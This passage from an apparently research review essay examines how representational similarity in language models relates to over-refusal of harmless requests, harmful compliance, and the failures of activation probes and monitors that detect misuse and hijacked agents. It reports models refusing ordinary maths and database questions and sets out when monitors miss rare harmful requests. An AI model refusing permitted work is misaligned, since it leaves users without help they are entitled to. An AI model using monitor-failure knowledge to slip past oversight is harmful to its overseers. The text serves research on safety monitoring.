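Similarity does not easily explain why the model refused maths problems. A school maths problem has little in common with a break-in, but after training with Alpaca the model refused 96% of them, a much higher share than of the Koala requests. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands such as "drop" and "inject" can sound dangerous, which might explain why the model also refused 99% of database questions, but maths problems contain few such words. The harmful requests and the Alpaca instructions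 came from different collections, so the model may have learned to tell them apart by style and refuse whatever did not look like Alpaca. Trigger-matched examples share the style of the harmful requests, so style would no longer separate the two groups and the model would have to learn something closer to harm itself.

### From group averages to single requests

Xue and colleagues also looked for similarity inside the model. They trained Llama 2 on refusals alone, gave it the Koala requests, and compared its internal vectors for each request with those for the refusal triggers. On average, the refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than the accepted ones were.

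This is the most direct evidence that similarity is associated with over-refusal, but a difference between averages may not help much in predicting individual refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that similarity is normally distributed with a mean of 0.60 for refused requests and 0.55 for accepted ones, and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The AUC would then be only about 0.64. Xue and colleagues do not report an AUC or any other measure of how well similarity predicts refusals on held-out requests.

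The rewording experiment does not rely on vectors that training may already have changed, but the looser rewordings are also shorter and vaguer. "Explain the steps to access a filing cabinet" calls for a procedure, while "Discuss how to safely obtain documents" could be answered in general terms. A model might refuse vague requests less often, regardless of how similar they are to anything in its training. Refusals hardly fell at level 1, which changed the wording but kept the details. This is weak evidence that the exact phrasing matters less than the details. However, the level 1 rewordings often kept the most recognisable words, including "filing cabinet", so those words may still be causing the refusals.

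Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a method that can overcount or undercount. In Jordan's tests, a search for typical refusal openings counted 33% of GPT-5 mini's replies as refusals, while the judges counted 21%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search counted 7% and the judges 11.5%. The error is probably smaller in older models, whose refusals are more formulaic. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a keyword search with two AI judges on a small 2024 model, and the results differed by at most 12 percentage points. An error of that size could not produce the whole fall from 71% to 45%.

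### Overlap between harmful and harmless requests

Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) that models over-refuse because they represent some harmless requests much as they represent harmful ones. They trained probes to distinguish 100 harmful requests from 100 ordinary ones, using the last token's vector at each layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the newest from 2024. The probes separated these two groups well but classified most of 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench as harmful. The researchers also translated Llama 3's internal vectors into words layer by layer. Ordinary requests produced words like "sure", harmful ones produced words like "sorry", and the OR-Bench requests produced both.

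However, the probes may have learned to detect alarming words rather than harm. The ordinary requests came from Alpaca and rarely contain alarming words, so a probe that only detected such words would have separated the training groups equally well. It would also have classified the OR-Bench requests as harmful, since they were designed to sound dangerous. Adding harmless requests with alarming words to the training data would make the test fairer.

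Lu and colleagues measured the overlap in a way that follows more directly from how training works. A model's gradient for a request shows how each of its weights would have to change to make a refusal more likely. Training on one request changes the weights along that request's gradient, which also changes the response to any other request with a similar gradient. In simplified form, after one training step on a harmful request x, the refusal score of another request x′ changes by:

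η × g(x′) · g(x)

Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient. Suppose the harmful request has the gradient (2, 1), a harmless question about cutting jobs at a company has (2, 0), and a question about hurricanes has (0, 0.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the harmful request raises its refusal score by 0.5, that of the jobs question by 0.4 and that of the hurricane question by 0.05. The score of the jobs question rises 80% as much as that of the harmful request, although the jobs question was not in the training data. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for forgotten facts has the same structure, but uses the overlap of two keys instead of two gradients.

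Lu and colleagues tracked a version of this measure during safety training, using 25 harmful, 25 harmful-sounding and 25 ordinary requests. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding requests was high from the start and stayed about the same, so it can't have come from the model learning to refuse both. That is a possible explanation for the similarity Xue and colleagues found.

They then reduced the similarity to see whether over-refusal would fall. Before safety training, they trained the early and middle layers to produce different vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones that sound harmful, using 500 harmful requests and the 250 harmless ones from XSTest. The models then received the same safety training as the comparison models. On OR-Bench, which was not used in training, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell from 66% to 29% and Llama 3's from 41% to 15%. The share of safe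 responses to harmful requests fell by only one or two percentage points. Llama 3 did slightly worse on tests of general knowledge.

Training on more harmless examples does not fully explain the improvement. When the researchers added the XSTest requests to ordinary safety training instead, Qwen still refused 47% of OR-Bench requests and Llama 3 refused 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the separation stage used 500 additional harmful requests.

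Lu and colleagues also try to prove that moving the vectors apart must make the gradients less similar, but the proof has a gap. It shows that the gradient similarity is at most some quantity and that this quantity is at least as large as the overlap of the vectors, so the similarity could still exceed the overlap. The evidence therefore comes from their measurements, which show that gradient similarity fell substantially after the separation stage. This experiment supports the interference hypothesis more strongly than a correlation would, because the researchers changed the similarity and refusals changed with it.

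Before such a separation stage, harmful and merely harmful-sounding requests are hard to tell apart in the middle layers. Lu and colleagues sorted the vectors for the 550 XSTest requests, both harmful and harmless, into two clusters and compared the clusters with the labels. Agreement was below 76% at every layer, compared with 55% for always choosing the larger group. But clustering finds the most prominent division, which might be topic or length. A probe trained on labelled examples could find a weaker signal of harm that clustering misses.

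### Judging harm and triggering refusal

A model could judge a request harmless and refuse it anyway, but all of this treats refusal as a single decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of this split in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They compared the last token of the user's request with the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the closing markers that the chat software adds to mark the end of the user's message. Models refuse much less often without these markers, so part of the decision to refuse seems to form at the markers.

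Zhao and colleagues found that the vectors at the last token of the request grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were closer to other harmless requests. The vectors at the last token of the prompt grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, and these same harmless requests were closer to refused harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that the directions for harm and refusal also differ in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. They computed the harm direction by subtracting the average vector for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, at the last token of the request. Adding either direction to the model's vectors made it refuse harmless requests.

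To distinguish their effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". A reader of the blog post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as refusing to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words of refusal, and "No" is one of them. The unchanged answer about the cake therefore doesn't show that the model's judgement was unchanged. The result for harmful requests is more informative, because adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", the opposite of what would happen if it made requests seem more harmful.

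The separation between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer as well as the token. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions were least similar in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It found the same structure in five model families.

These findings suggest another possible explanation for the overlap in the other studies. Xue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both took their vectors from the last token of the input. If that token was one of the closing markers, refused requests may have looked alike there because the model was about to refuse them all. To predict refusals, a developer should measure similarity at the last token of the request, where the vector reflects the decision less. But if over-refused requests look harmless at that token, as Zhao and colleagues found, similarity there will fail to predict many refusals, and those refusals must result from how the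 model gets from its judgement of the request to a refusal.

Overlap in judging harm and overlap in triggering refusal also need different remedies. If the model classifies a question about cutting jobs as a threat, it needs to represent the two differently, which the method of Lu and colleagues is designed to achieve. If it classifies the question as harmless but the phrasing still triggers a refusal, the link between the phrasing and the refusal needs to be weaker, and trigger-matched examples may weaken it. A developer could also use the harm signal to override the refusal, and Zhao and colleagues propose using that signal to identify over-refusals. None of these studies checked which kind of overlap its remedy had reduced. Comparing vectors at both tokens before and after the remedy would be a simple way to find out.

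A refusal learned for one kind of harm may also affect unrelated requests. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* reports that the harm direction varies between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. So even if a harmless chemistry question is easy to distinguish at one token from a request for a weapon, it might still trigger the same refusal as a request for help with fraud.

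### Harmful requests that resemble accepted ones

The same theory predicts the opposite error, answering harmful requests. Training a model to answer a harmless request makes it more likely to answer other requests with similar gradients, and some of those may be harmful. The risk should be greatest for a harmful request that closely resembles many requests the model has learned to answer. The results for trigger-matched data fit this prediction. Of the helpful examples, the matched ones were closest to the harmful requests, and they led to more harmful compliance than Alpaca or the looser rewordings did.

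A model can also answer a harmful request because of an error in judging harm or in triggering refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the representations of harmful requests the model answered were closer to those of other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but closer to those of accepted requests at the last token of the prompt. The model had apparently represented these requests as harmful and still did not refuse them. A monitor that reads the harm signal could therefore catch some harmful requests that the model answers, but not those that look harmless at both tokens.

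In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. They tested 21 open-weight models, most of them small or from 2024 and earlier. On OR-Bench, Llama 3 8B refused 11% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B did better on both, at 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata, a model for Hindi, did badly on both, at 41% and 12%. If models differed only in how cautious they were, those that refused more harmless requests would comply with fewer harmful ones. These models must therefore also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

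Successive models from one company also differ in both ways. Anthropic found that, on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. A stricter threshold alone could explain both changes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled both harmful and harmless requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which a change of threshold cannot achieve. If similarity causes these errors, it should help explain why some models separate the requests better than others, but developers cannot use it to determine how strict a model's threshold is.

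## Missing rare harmful patterns

A monitor can also miss a harmful request because such requests are rare and closely resemble harmless ones. When a user who has just lost a job asks which bridges are tallest, the warning sign is the job loss together with the question, and almost all other questions about tall bridges are innocent. Three different faults could make a model or monitor overlook the request, and each needs a different fix.

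| Cause of the miss | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature: the model never formed a distinct feature for the pattern. | Even a probe trained on many examples cannot tell the pattern from similar harmless requests. | Train the model on more examples of the pattern. |
| Crowding: the feature exists, but common neighbours produce readings almost as high. | A probe separates the pattern well from ordinary requests but poorly from its neighbours. | Train the monitor on the neighbours, or add a second check. |
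| Strict threshold: the monitor tells the cases apart, but the cut-off is too high. | The pattern scores above nearly all harmless requests and still below the cut-off. | Lower the cut-off. |

Crowding is the kind of interference that similarity should predict. A count of misses alone cannot distinguish it from the other two.

### Which features a network leaves out

Toy models suggest how a feature can go missing. When the networks of Elhage and colleagues could not fit all their features through the narrow layer, they left out the least important ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, explains this as a trade-off between the cost of dropping a feature and the interference from keeping it. In simplified form, a network gains by representing a feature if:

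I × p > I × q × e² + J × p × d²

The left side is the loss from omitting the feature, where I is its importance and p is the share of inputs that contain it, always at strength 1. The first term on the right is the loss from false readings, where q is the share of inputs that contain only the feature's neighbours and e is the size of the false reading they cause. In the last term, J is the neighbours' importance and d is the error that the feature causes in their readings.

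Suppose that a pattern appears in 1 in 10,000 inputs, and ignore the last term for now. If its neighbours appear in 10% of inputs, representing the pattern is worthwhile only if the false readings stay below about 0.03. If the neighbours appear in 0.1% of inputs, false readings of up to 0.3 are acceptable. Rare features can therefore share a small space with each other, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out, because they are seldom active together. A rare feature with common neighbours, like the question about bridges, has a much lower limit on false readings.

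Importance also matters because of the last term. If the neighbours are ten times as important as the pattern, the network does better without the pattern when it disturbs their readings by more than about 0.3, even if false readings never occur.

A network can reduce false readings with a stronger bias, but this also weakens the true reading, as happened to "Christmas" in Prieto and colleagues' Wikipedia networks. There may be no sharp line between a missing feature and one suppressed by interference from its neighbours.

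This is consistent with the earlier finding that a network can represent more features when all of them are rare. When one feature is much rarer than its neighbours, representing it helps the network little, and the neighbours still interfere with it. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate phase in which directions already overlap but the network still does not represent some features. Finding many overlapping features in a model therefore does not prove that it has room for every feature.

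In a language model's pretraining, a feature is important if it helps predict the next token, whether or not it signals harm. A user's distress may hardly change how a typical text about bridges continues, so representing the combination of distress and bridges would reduce the training loss very little. Safety training can make such a pattern more important, but probably only if its data include similar examples.

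Rarity also slows learning. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that when a sparse autoencoder learns an isolated feature, the average update to the feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. For the same error, a feature active in 1 of 10,000 inputs gets an average update 100 times smaller than one active in 1 of 100. The paper proposes a training method that divides out this factor. Ordinary gradient descent has the same bias in other networks, but the optimisers used for language models rescale updates, which may partly correct it.

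### Missing from the model or only from the tool

Sparse autoencoders can miss rare features. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives an example from a collection of bird photographs, very few of which show a bird with purple underparts. The autoencoder formed no separate feature for purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for this property showed a bird that had it. Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders also found almost only common features in artificial data.

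But an autoencoder may lack a feature that the original model has, so while these failures are good evidence that autoencoders overlook rare features, they are weak evidence that language models do.

A probe trained on labelled examples is a more direct check, but examples of a rare pattern are hard to find. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect spam emails or dishonest answers. They used either an equally small number of negative examples or a much larger one (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The larger number raised the average AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

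Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write more spam emails. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but probes got worse when artificial examples outnumbered real ones by ten or twenty to one. The probes may have started to detect GPT-4o mini's style.

Spam is common on the internet, so a language model sees many examples of it in training. The experiment shows that a probe can learn to detect something from a few examples when the model already represents it. It does not test patterns that are rare in the model's training data. The test sets were also half positive, and the negative examples were not selected to resemble the positive ones. If a probe fails after training on five examples of a rare harm, the model may lack the feature, or five examples may be too few. A developer can narrow this down by adding examples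 until the probe stops improving.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also overlook rare things, and the usual explanation has little to do with similarity. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied the share of images that contained it. When the share fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Mitroff and Biggs analysed data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports.

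In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) found that the frequency of targets affected two decision thresholds but not sensitivity (d′). When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before calling an item a target, and they gave up searching sooner.

Misses can rise from 7% to 30% without any loss of sensitivity if false alarms fall enough to compensate. If people also started with 7% false alarms (an invented figure), their sensitivity, d′, would be 2.95. With the same d′ and 30% misses, false alarms would fall to about 0.8%.

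*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Going from medium to low prevalence shifted the decision threshold by an average of 1.80 standard deviations. Sensitivity differed by 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80, but it is unlikely to explain such a large difference between the two measures. The threshold shifted more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that no target was present.

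Other explanations for these misses don't involve similarity either. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that misses are easy to reduce by letting people correct their answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

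Similarity may still influence how far a shifted threshold spreads. Son, Park and Hyun had people alternate between two searches and varied how often the target appeared in only one of them. This frequency affected performance in the other search mainly when the items in the two searches looked alike (*Asia Pacific Conference on Vision 2016 Abstracts*, 2016).

Unbalanced training data can shift a classifier's threshold, much as boredom can shift a person's. Suppose a standard classifier has learned from equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and gives a new request a 90% chance of being harmful. If only 1% of its training examples had been harmful, the same evidence would give the request a chance of about 8%, because the odds fall from 9 to 1 to about 1 to 11. The classifier's ranking of requests need not change, so its AUC can stay the same, but with a cut-off of 50% it now misses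 the request. The developer can fix this by lowering the cut-off, without changing any representation.

### How lookalikes turn into misses

Developers cannot lower the cut-off freely, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones and false alarms accumulate quickly. The detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study of hijacked agents caught 77.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 19.2% of other sessions. If 2% of sessions contained an attack, 10,000 sessions would produce about 154 true alerts and 1,882 false ones. The detector's precision, the share of alerts that are real, would be 7.6%.

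The detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble harmful ones. Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test. Changing only this share moved precision from 3.9% to 11.7%.

An operator who finds so many false alerts unacceptable will raise the threshold. We can estimate how this affects attack detection by assuming that the scores of attacks, hard negatives and ordinary sessions follow normal curves of equal width. The three detection rates then determine how far apart the curves are. These curves give an overall AUC of 0.87, close to the actual 0.879, so the assumption is reasonable. The last column of the table shows how many attacks the detector would catch if the operator allowed false alarms on only 1% of harmless sessions.

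| Harmless sessions | Precision at the original threshold | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 11.7% | 34% |
| 27% hard negatives | 7.6% | 20% |
| Hard negatives only | 3.9% | 10% |

With the original mixture, the stricter threshold would raise the miss rate from 23% to 80%, although the detector's scores would not change. The lookalikes would cause only part of this, because attacks also overlap with ordinary sessions. Without the lookalikes, the detector would still miss 66% of attacks. With the original mixture and a base rate of 2%, fewer than 30% of the alerts would be real even at the stricter threshold.

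The detector's input is a record of the tools an agent used, not a model's internal activity. Its results illustrate how lookalikes affect any detector, but they cannot show that similar representations were the cause.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that a detector can score well by learning cues unrelated to the attacks themselves. A detector that used the full text of each session had an AUC of 0.999, but much of the text came from templates that differed between attacks and harmless sessions. The token "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless sessions used for training and in 5% of attacked ones. On a second benchmark, that detector and all the others trained on the first did no better than chance. A monitor that has learned such a cue will miss attacks that lack it, regardless of how similar they are to anything harmless.

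### High AUC, low detection

AUC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but an operator who has to avoid false alarms can use only the strictest ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The best probe had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development data. On test data, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught only 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best of the language models that read the text caught 55%. If 1 conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms at this threshold would be real.

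In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) required each monitor to catch at least 80% of cases using a threshold fixed in advance and meant to keep false alarms below 5%. A monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUC of 0.957 but caught 64%. One that predicted whether a model would refuse had an AUC of 0.935 and caught 72%. Both combined a model's internal activity with information from the visible text.

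The high-stakes monitor missed many cases because its threshold was too strict. Being 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5% takes at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Gao had only 69, so the threshold had to be very strict, and the monitor raised false alarms on only 0.7% of the harmless test cases. With a threshold set for a 10% limit, it caught 74% of high-stakes cases and had 2.3% false alarms. A busy service might need a limit of 0.1%, which would require almost 3,000 harmless cases by the same calculation.

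A better threshold would have improved the refusal monitor less. When Gao removed the safety margin from a version that used only internal activity, detection rose from 72% to 75%. Most of the remaining misses must come from overlap between the scores of requests the model refused and those it answered.

In a third test, an agent read a planted instruction, and the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry it out. One monitor had an AUC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% setting. It also had no false alarms, so its threshold was too high for the test data. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, but their actual rates were 19% and 20%. A threshold that suits one set of tasks may be too strict or too lenient for another.

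This test also gave the agent ten attempts at each task. If the attempts were independent, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per attempt would wrongly flag 40% of harmless tasks at least once. To keep false alarms per task low, the operator has to set a stricter threshold for each attempt, which leads to more misses.

### Probes for real traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google uses to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers tested their probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, using harmless security questions as hard negatives, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach exploited a software vulnerability. The probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attacks, and it flagged 6.7% of the hard negatives and 0.7% of ordinary short requests.

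This balance reflects how Kramár and colleagues weighted different errors. When choosing the threshold, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The data they used to choose it contained no hard negatives, and in their overall error score a false alarm on a hard negative counted less than half as much as a miss. Assuming normal curves as before, raising the threshold until the probe flagged only 0.7% of hard negatives would have increased its miss rate from about 9% to 34%.

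Kramár and colleagues eased this trade-off by having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model, which reads the text. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. This second check could help with crowding, because the language model may detect a difference that the probe misses.

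In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the internal activity of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions and flagged 5.4% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, caught 72.7% with a threshold set the same way. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged only 0.6%, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases it was measured on.

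On a separate set of 1,000 harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions, a stricter threshold reduced the probe's false alarms from 5.7% to 2.0% but raised its misses from 21% to 32%. Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on more than 230,000 harmful passages, and it was still improving as they added data. These results show that a probe can separate a well-documented kind of harm from similar harmless work, but not how well it would detect a kind of attack with only a few known examples.

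### The missing measurement

None of these detector studies tested whether the similarity between a model's representations of a rare harmful pattern and its harmless neighbours predicts misses. The results on hard negatives come closest, but they compare broad groups labelled as lookalikes by the researchers or in their data, without measuring similarity inside a model, and they count false alarms rather than misses. It remains unknown whether monitors most often miss the patterns with the closest harmless neighbours.

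To test whether similarity between representations predicts which harmful patterns a monitor misses, researchers would need many rare patterns, such as different indirect signs of distress or different ways of disguising an attack. For each pattern, they would measure the similarity between its representation and those of its nearest harmless neighbours. They would then train a monitor, fix its threshold on harmless requests and record the share of each pattern's examples that it misses. A thousand examples of one pattern would make its miss rate more precise but would provide only one point for the comparison between similarity and miss rate.

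Researchers have to measure similarity from the model before they train the monitor. The gap between a trained monitor's scores for a pattern and for its neighbours would predict misses well, but the prediction would be nearly circular because the same scores determine the misses.

The researchers would also need two AUCs for each pattern, one against its nearest neighbours and one against ordinary requests. If closer neighbours cause crowding, the AUC against neighbours should fall as similarity rises, while the AUC against ordinary requests stays high. If a pattern is often missed even though both AUCs are high, the threshold is the more likely cause. If a probe trained on plenty of examples cannot distinguish a pattern from its neighbours at any layer, the model may never have formed a feature for that pattern, and this may be why the pattern's representation is so similar to theirs.

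## Designing a test that separates similarity from other causes

Few experiments have changed the similarity between two representations while keeping everything else the same. Kaplan and colleagues used four kinds of invented name, for example, which differed in spelling as well as in how similar their representations were. The protocol below tests whether a language model confuses two people more often when it represents their names similarly. The protocol requires a model with downloadable weights, because researchers have to read and change its internal vectors.

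The model reads notes on 12 invented clients of a clinic, such as "Niamh is allergic to latex and visits on Tuesdays". A question then names one client, the target, and asks what that client is allergic to. Another client is the competitor, and the other ten are fillers, whose names are not similar to the target's in spelling or in the model's internal representations. Each client has a different allergy, so a wrong answer usually shows whose note it came from. Chattaraj and Raj also named the label in each of their questions, because the model then has little searching to do and its errors are more likely to come from interference.

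### Decisions to make in advance

Researchers should record their predictions before they see any errors. The main prediction is that, at a given level of spelling similarity, the model will give the competitor's allergy more often as internal similarity rises. Researchers should also record the smallest difference in error rate that matters, such as 3 percentage points between the lowest and highest levels of internal similarity. Finally, they should state what would count against the prediction, such as an error rate that stays flat or falls as internal similarity rises.

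In the same record, researchers should specify how they will measure similarity, for example by the centred cosine similarity of the two names' vectors at three early or middle layers. They should compute it from sentences that each mention only one of the two people, so that the vectors cannot already reflect confusion between them. They can use attention scores as a second measure if they specify this in advance.

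Researchers can run a pilot study with other names to find how long the notes must be for the model to make any errors. Exclusion rules need more care. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), a study of words that models recognise but fail to produce, dropped 25 multiple-choice questions because an automatic judge had accepted one of the wrong options as an answer. Such a rule is sensible, but it may remove more trials from one condition than from another. In the clinic test, researchers could drop any target whose allergy the model gets wrong when all the other clients are fillers. They should then report the exclusions for each condition and repeat the analysis with the dropped targets included.

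Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show how strict a registered test can be. They had found a result about two connected components of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and registered a replication on 24 new prompts. The effect stayed within both size limits they had set. But they had also registered a comparison with control components, and most of the control effects were too small to distinguish from numerical noise. Because their rule required every criterion to pass, they still treat the result as exploratory.

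### Finding names that are alike in only one way

Researchers can start with 600 first names and measure both kinds of similarity for all 179,700 pairs. To measure spelling similarity, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares the three-letter sequences in two names. "Keiko" contains kei, eik and iko, and "Keith" contains kei, eit and ith. They share one of five distinct sequences, so their overlap is 0.2. "Siobhan" and "Niamh" share none, so their overlap is 0.

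Two names from one language are good candidates for internal similarity without similar spelling. For the reverse, good candidates are names that begin alike but come from different languages. The pairs in this table are guesses that researchers would have to check by measuring the vectors:

| | Unlike inside the model | Alike inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unlike on the page | Keiko, Trevor | Siobhan, Niamh |
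| Alike on the page | Keiko, Keith | Marina, Marisa |

Crossing four bands of internal similarity with two levels of spelling similarity gives eight cells. Two bands would be too few, because interference may behave differently at intermediate levels of internal similarity. The cell with similar spelling and dissimilar vectors will probably be the hardest to fill, since names that share tokens tend to have similar vectors. If too few pairs qualify, adding names to the pool is better than widening the bands. Pairs such as "Sean" and "Shawn" should be excluded, because the model may treat them as two spellings of one name.

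Several other things have to stay equal across the cells:

- **Target.** Each target meets a competitor from every cell, so that differences in difficulty between targets cancel out.
- **Frequency.** The competitors' names are about equally common in a large public collection of text and have the same number of tokens.
- **Length and format.** Every note follows one template. *Context Poisoning* kept the number of records at 300 and their total length constant, and every model still got worse when all the records had the same format as the right one.
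- **Number of competitors.** There is always one, because adding competitors lowers accuracy, as Wang and Sun found.
- **Position.** The competitor's note is three places before the target's in half of the trials and three places after it in the other half. A filler takes the matching place on the other side.

Each name should also serve equally often as target and as competitor, and the allergies should rotate among the clients.

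### How many trials

The usual 95% interval for an error rate p measured in n independent trials, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At an error rate of 5%, 200 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200), or about 3 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 1 point either way takes 1.96² × 0.0475/0.01², or about 1,825 trials. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so an interval one third as wide takes nine times as many trials.

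The formula is also only approximate when errors are few. *Position* (2025), a paper on small tests of language models, advises against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. For 10 errors in 200 trials, the formula gives an interval of 2.0% to 8.0%, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 2.7% to 9.0%.

Comparing two cells takes more data than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10%, researchers need about 430 independent trials in each cell. For a rise from 5% to 8%, they need about 1,060 per cell, or roughly 8,500 across all eight cells. An analysis of the trend across all four bands can use fewer trials if errors rise steadily.

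### Trials that share a name

If the model finds it hard to keep track of Niamh, trials about Niamh will tend to fail together. Twenty such trials are less informative than one trial about each of 20 people. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of trials by:

1 + ρ(k − 1)

Here k is the number of trials per name and ρ is the correlation between trials with the same name. With 20 trials per name and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 5,300 trials instead of 1,825. With five trials per name, the factor is 1.4 and the test needs about 2,560 trials, but it also needs 511 names. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage, accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error.

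The correction assumes that each trial belongs to one group, whereas every trial in the clinic test involves two names. A mixed-effects model can handle both:

log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁ × internal + β₂ × spelling + t + c + p

The coefficients β₁ and β₂ are the effects of the two kinds of similarity. The other terms capture how error-prone a particular target (t), competitor (c) or pair (p) is. The model assumes that these tendencies vary around zero and estimates how widely. This makes it less likely that errors on a few difficult names will be mistaken for an effect of similarity. If β₁ is 0.5 per band, moving up one band raises a 5% error rate to about 8%.

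The pair term matters because extra trials with the same pair, such as Siobhan and Niamh, add no new values of internal similarity. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that an analysis of grouped questions needs a term for each question and each group. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) uses this kind of model for maths problems in many languages, with separate terms for templates, languages and AI models, so that differences in difficulty do not inflate the effects of interest.

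Similarity may also affect some targets more than others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends letting an effect vary between items when each item appears in several conditions, as the targets do here. It also warns against generalising from fewer than five independent AI models. A test on three models therefore gives three separate results and little evidence about other models.

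### Changing the model directly

Even well-matched names may differ in some way that nobody measured. Interventions avoid this problem by comparing the model's answers to the same notes before and after a change to its internal activity.

Researchers can remove the competitor's content by adapting Gong's method for letters. They find the subspace that encodes who a note is about, then subtract the part of the competitor's vectors that lies in it, over the whole note and at every layer. They should not erase the allergy, because that would stop the model from giving that answer whatever the cause of the confusion.

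Repeating the removal with the attention weights frozen at their original values can distinguish two kinds of interference. If errors fall only when the weights can change, the similar name was drawing attention to the wrong note. If they also fall with the weights frozen, the name was also influencing later steps.

Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions is a weak control because it removes too little. Gong proves that such a subspace contains, on average, a share of the content equal to its share of the dimensions. Removing 19 of 512 dimensions, as in the smallest of Gong's models, takes away less than 4% of the content on average, so this control can't rule out that any large disturbance would have helped. Two better controls are a random change that alters the vectors by the same length and the removal of a filler's name. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation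 Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds that results depend on the value that replaces the removed content and on how researchers score the effect.

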